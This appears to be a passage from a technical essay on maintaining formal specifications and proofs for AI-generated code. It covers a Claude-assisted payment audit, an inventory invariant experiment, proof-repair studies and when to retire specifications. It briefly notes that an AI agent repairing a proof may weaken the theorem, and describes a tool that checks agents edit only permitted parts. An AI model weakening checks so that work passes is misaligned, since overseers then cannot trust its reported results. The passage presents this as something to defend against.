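The plain function was best or joint best for all seven models. With SAM, Haiku's logic was mostly right, but it scored zero because it copied from the restaurant's code a way of connecting actions that the library doesn't accept, so none of its actions ran. Many of the TLA+ losses came from grading that required every action to produce a next state, whereas people who write TLA+ normally make a forbidden action impossible. A team that wants an AI to keep rewriting a specification as the code changes has some reason to choose the simplest form, though the form made no difference with the strongest model.

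Claude agents also built a TLA+ model of the payment process, including lost messages and other failures. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. In the most serious gap, a waiter cancels before Finix has finished creating the payment. The terminal still accepts the customer's card, so Finix charges the customer for a sale the register shows as cancelled, and the software never checks for the charge afterwards. In two test runs, the software recorded charges of $16.80 as full payment for orders of $21.80.

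The agents wrote a patch and checked the model again. This exposed a mistake in the patch, which a second version fixed. Dubray then reran all 23 scenarios on the patched software and compared the new recordings with the old specification. The specification didn't match six of the 99 new steps, and these were exactly the steps whose behaviour the patch had changed. This is strong evidence that recorded runs can locate drift, at least where the scenarios exercise the changed code. The patch also gave staff a new way to cancel that no scenario used, so the recordings wouldn't reveal a later change to it.

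A more serious weakness was that the recordings came from an emulator, a program in the same repository that imitates Finix. When Dubray sent one duplicate payment request to Finix's own test service, the original payment's number was not where the restaurant's code looked for it in the reply. The emulator contained the same misreading, so a recovery procedure that worked in every recording could never run against the real service. Teams that rely on an imitation of an outside service should regularly compare it with the real one.

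An early draft of the patch also issued refunds automatically. Dubray rejected this because it would have let every employee give refunds. Nobody had written down the rule restricting who could give them, and no check could have discovered it.

The audit and the fix took about a day of machine work. Dubray gives no price, but the comparison of models paused partway when it reached its spending limit. The study is small and covers one system, examined by its owner, and Claude models wrote, audited and patched the payment code. The code also had an explicit table of states, which made it easier to specify than most business software.

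### Eisele's inventory rule

Instructions given to a coding agent disappear when the conversation ends, and the next agent may never see them. In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) tried to preserve one rule, that stock must never become negative, by adding it to the checks on a small Java project. An agent wrote the code, the tests, a TLA+ model and a Lean proof.

The first version of the code has the same fault as the bank's overlapping payments. Two callers can both see that one item is left before either takes it, and stock ends at −1. A test makes this happen every time by holding both callers after the check until each has passed it. The three kinds of check cover different things:

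- The model checker found the order of events in which both callers reserve the last item.
- The Lean proof covers the arithmetic of a single reservation, which subtracts one from positive stock and otherwise leaves it alone. It doesn't rule out the race between two callers.
- The tests run the Java code. One of them tries the arithmetic on a thousand stock levels between zero and ten thousand.

Neither the model nor the proof establishes that the Java code matches its formal definition. If the next agent changes only the Java, both will still pass in every build, and only the tests can fail. The build could require someone to review the model whenever the Java class changes, or it could compare the model with recorded runs of the code.

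The rule is also incomplete, as Eisele acknowledges, because a method that refuses every reservation satisfies it. Tests have to check that available stock can be reserved and that each successful reservation uses one item. One agent wrote all the definitions, so they may share a misunderstanding. The experiment is a sensible way to keep a rule from being forgotten, but most of the protection for the actual Java code still comes from its tests.

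### Proof repair

A proof can break even when the program behaves as before. Suppose a programmer moves the body of `transfer` into a helper function. The old proof works by replacing `transfer` with its definition and simplifying the result. That definition is now only a call to the helper, which Lean can't simplify, so the proof fails. Fixing such a proof is called proof repair. According to slides from Lean (2026), the automatic solver Z3 was a poor fit for verifying whole programs because minor code edits could cause such breakages.

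Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often proofs break when code is refactored. They made 458 altered versions of short Lean programs, confirmed in Lean that each behaved like the original, and tried the old proofs on them. When the change moved code into a helper function, only 4.3 percent of human-written proofs survived on average, compared with 13.3 to 26.8 percent of proofs by three specialised AI models. But most of the damage was minor, and standard edits to a single name repaired 109 of the 139 failures they applied to. The programs were small, and the human proofs covered the easiest of them, so repairs in a large system will often be harder.

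Tools for repairing proofs existed before language models could repair them. Mandiga and Li mention PUMPKIN PATCH, which in 2018 learned repairs for Rocq proofs from earlier, related changes. AI agents can attempt a much wider range of repairs, including finding a new argument when the old one no longer works. OpenAI's Codex repaired the garbage collector's proofs after people had begun extending them to modifiable objects. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system in which repairing a compiler's code automatically triggers an update of its proofs. The researchers believe this is new.

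There are still few measurements of how much work this takes. Brooker spent about three hours, and an agent about a day, building the lease client with its models and proofs. Two years earlier, a first release without the models and proofs would have taken longer. Repairing part of the system after an edit should usually take less time than building all of it. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) describes an automated workflow that studies code, writes specifications and proves them. Syme reports that it produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases with almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems doesn't show how much each one guarantees, or how much work it takes to keep them valid as the code changes.

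AI models still fail fairly often on harder proofs. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) introduces a test based on TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+ models of any size. The best AI model proved 44.3 percent of the 70 hardest targets. A team whose protocol resembles those targets should keep someone who can repair proofs by hand.

An agent that repairs a proof may also weaken the theorem, so *CAPRI* (2026) requires each repair to pass two separate checks. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the proof, and another program checks that the agent edited only the part it had permission to change. Reviewers can then concentrate on authorised changes to the theorem and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. As proofs take less effort to produce, this review will probably account for most of the human work.

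### When to retire a specification

Specifications take effort to maintain, and outdated ones mislead people and agents. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* distinguishes teams that write a specification for one task, teams that keep it for later maintenance, and teams that edit only the specification and let AI produce the code. It adds that available tools often leave the maintenance strategy vague or unspecified.

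Eisele argues in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* for deleting most planning documents when a change ships. Any rule that must last should move to a place where a machine enforces it, such as a database constraint, an access policy or a test, and a short written record should remain only for reasons that code can't express. Breunig prefers to keep the written specification and update it after every decision, partly because an agent can use it to understand the implementation without searching all the code. Eisele's approach seems safer for most teams, since people are more likely to notice a failing test than an outdated paragraph. Breunig's log of decisions is worth keeping either way, because an agent can search it to learn why a piece of code exists.

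Code records what a system does, including its mistakes, so it can't show that a behaviour is wrong. Eisele therefore goes too far in calling code "the ultimate, executable specification". Eisele's own advice to separate lasting business rules from confirmed defects before rewriting an old system requires a standard other than the code.

A team can retire an executable specification when the behaviour it describes no longer exists, when a stronger specification covers everything it required, or when the people responsible decide they no longer want the rule. A failing check is not a reason to retire it, nor is its author's departure. If nobody remembers why a rule exists, the team should find out what harm it prevented before deleting it.

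Deleting a specification weakens the overall set unless another specification covers the same behaviour, so a deletion needs the same named approval and log entry as any other weakening. The team must also withdraw the published claims that depended on the deleted specification. If the bank closes its old payment system, it can delete the contract for that system's `transfer`. But if the replacement still moves money between accounts, its contract must include the rule about self-transfers.
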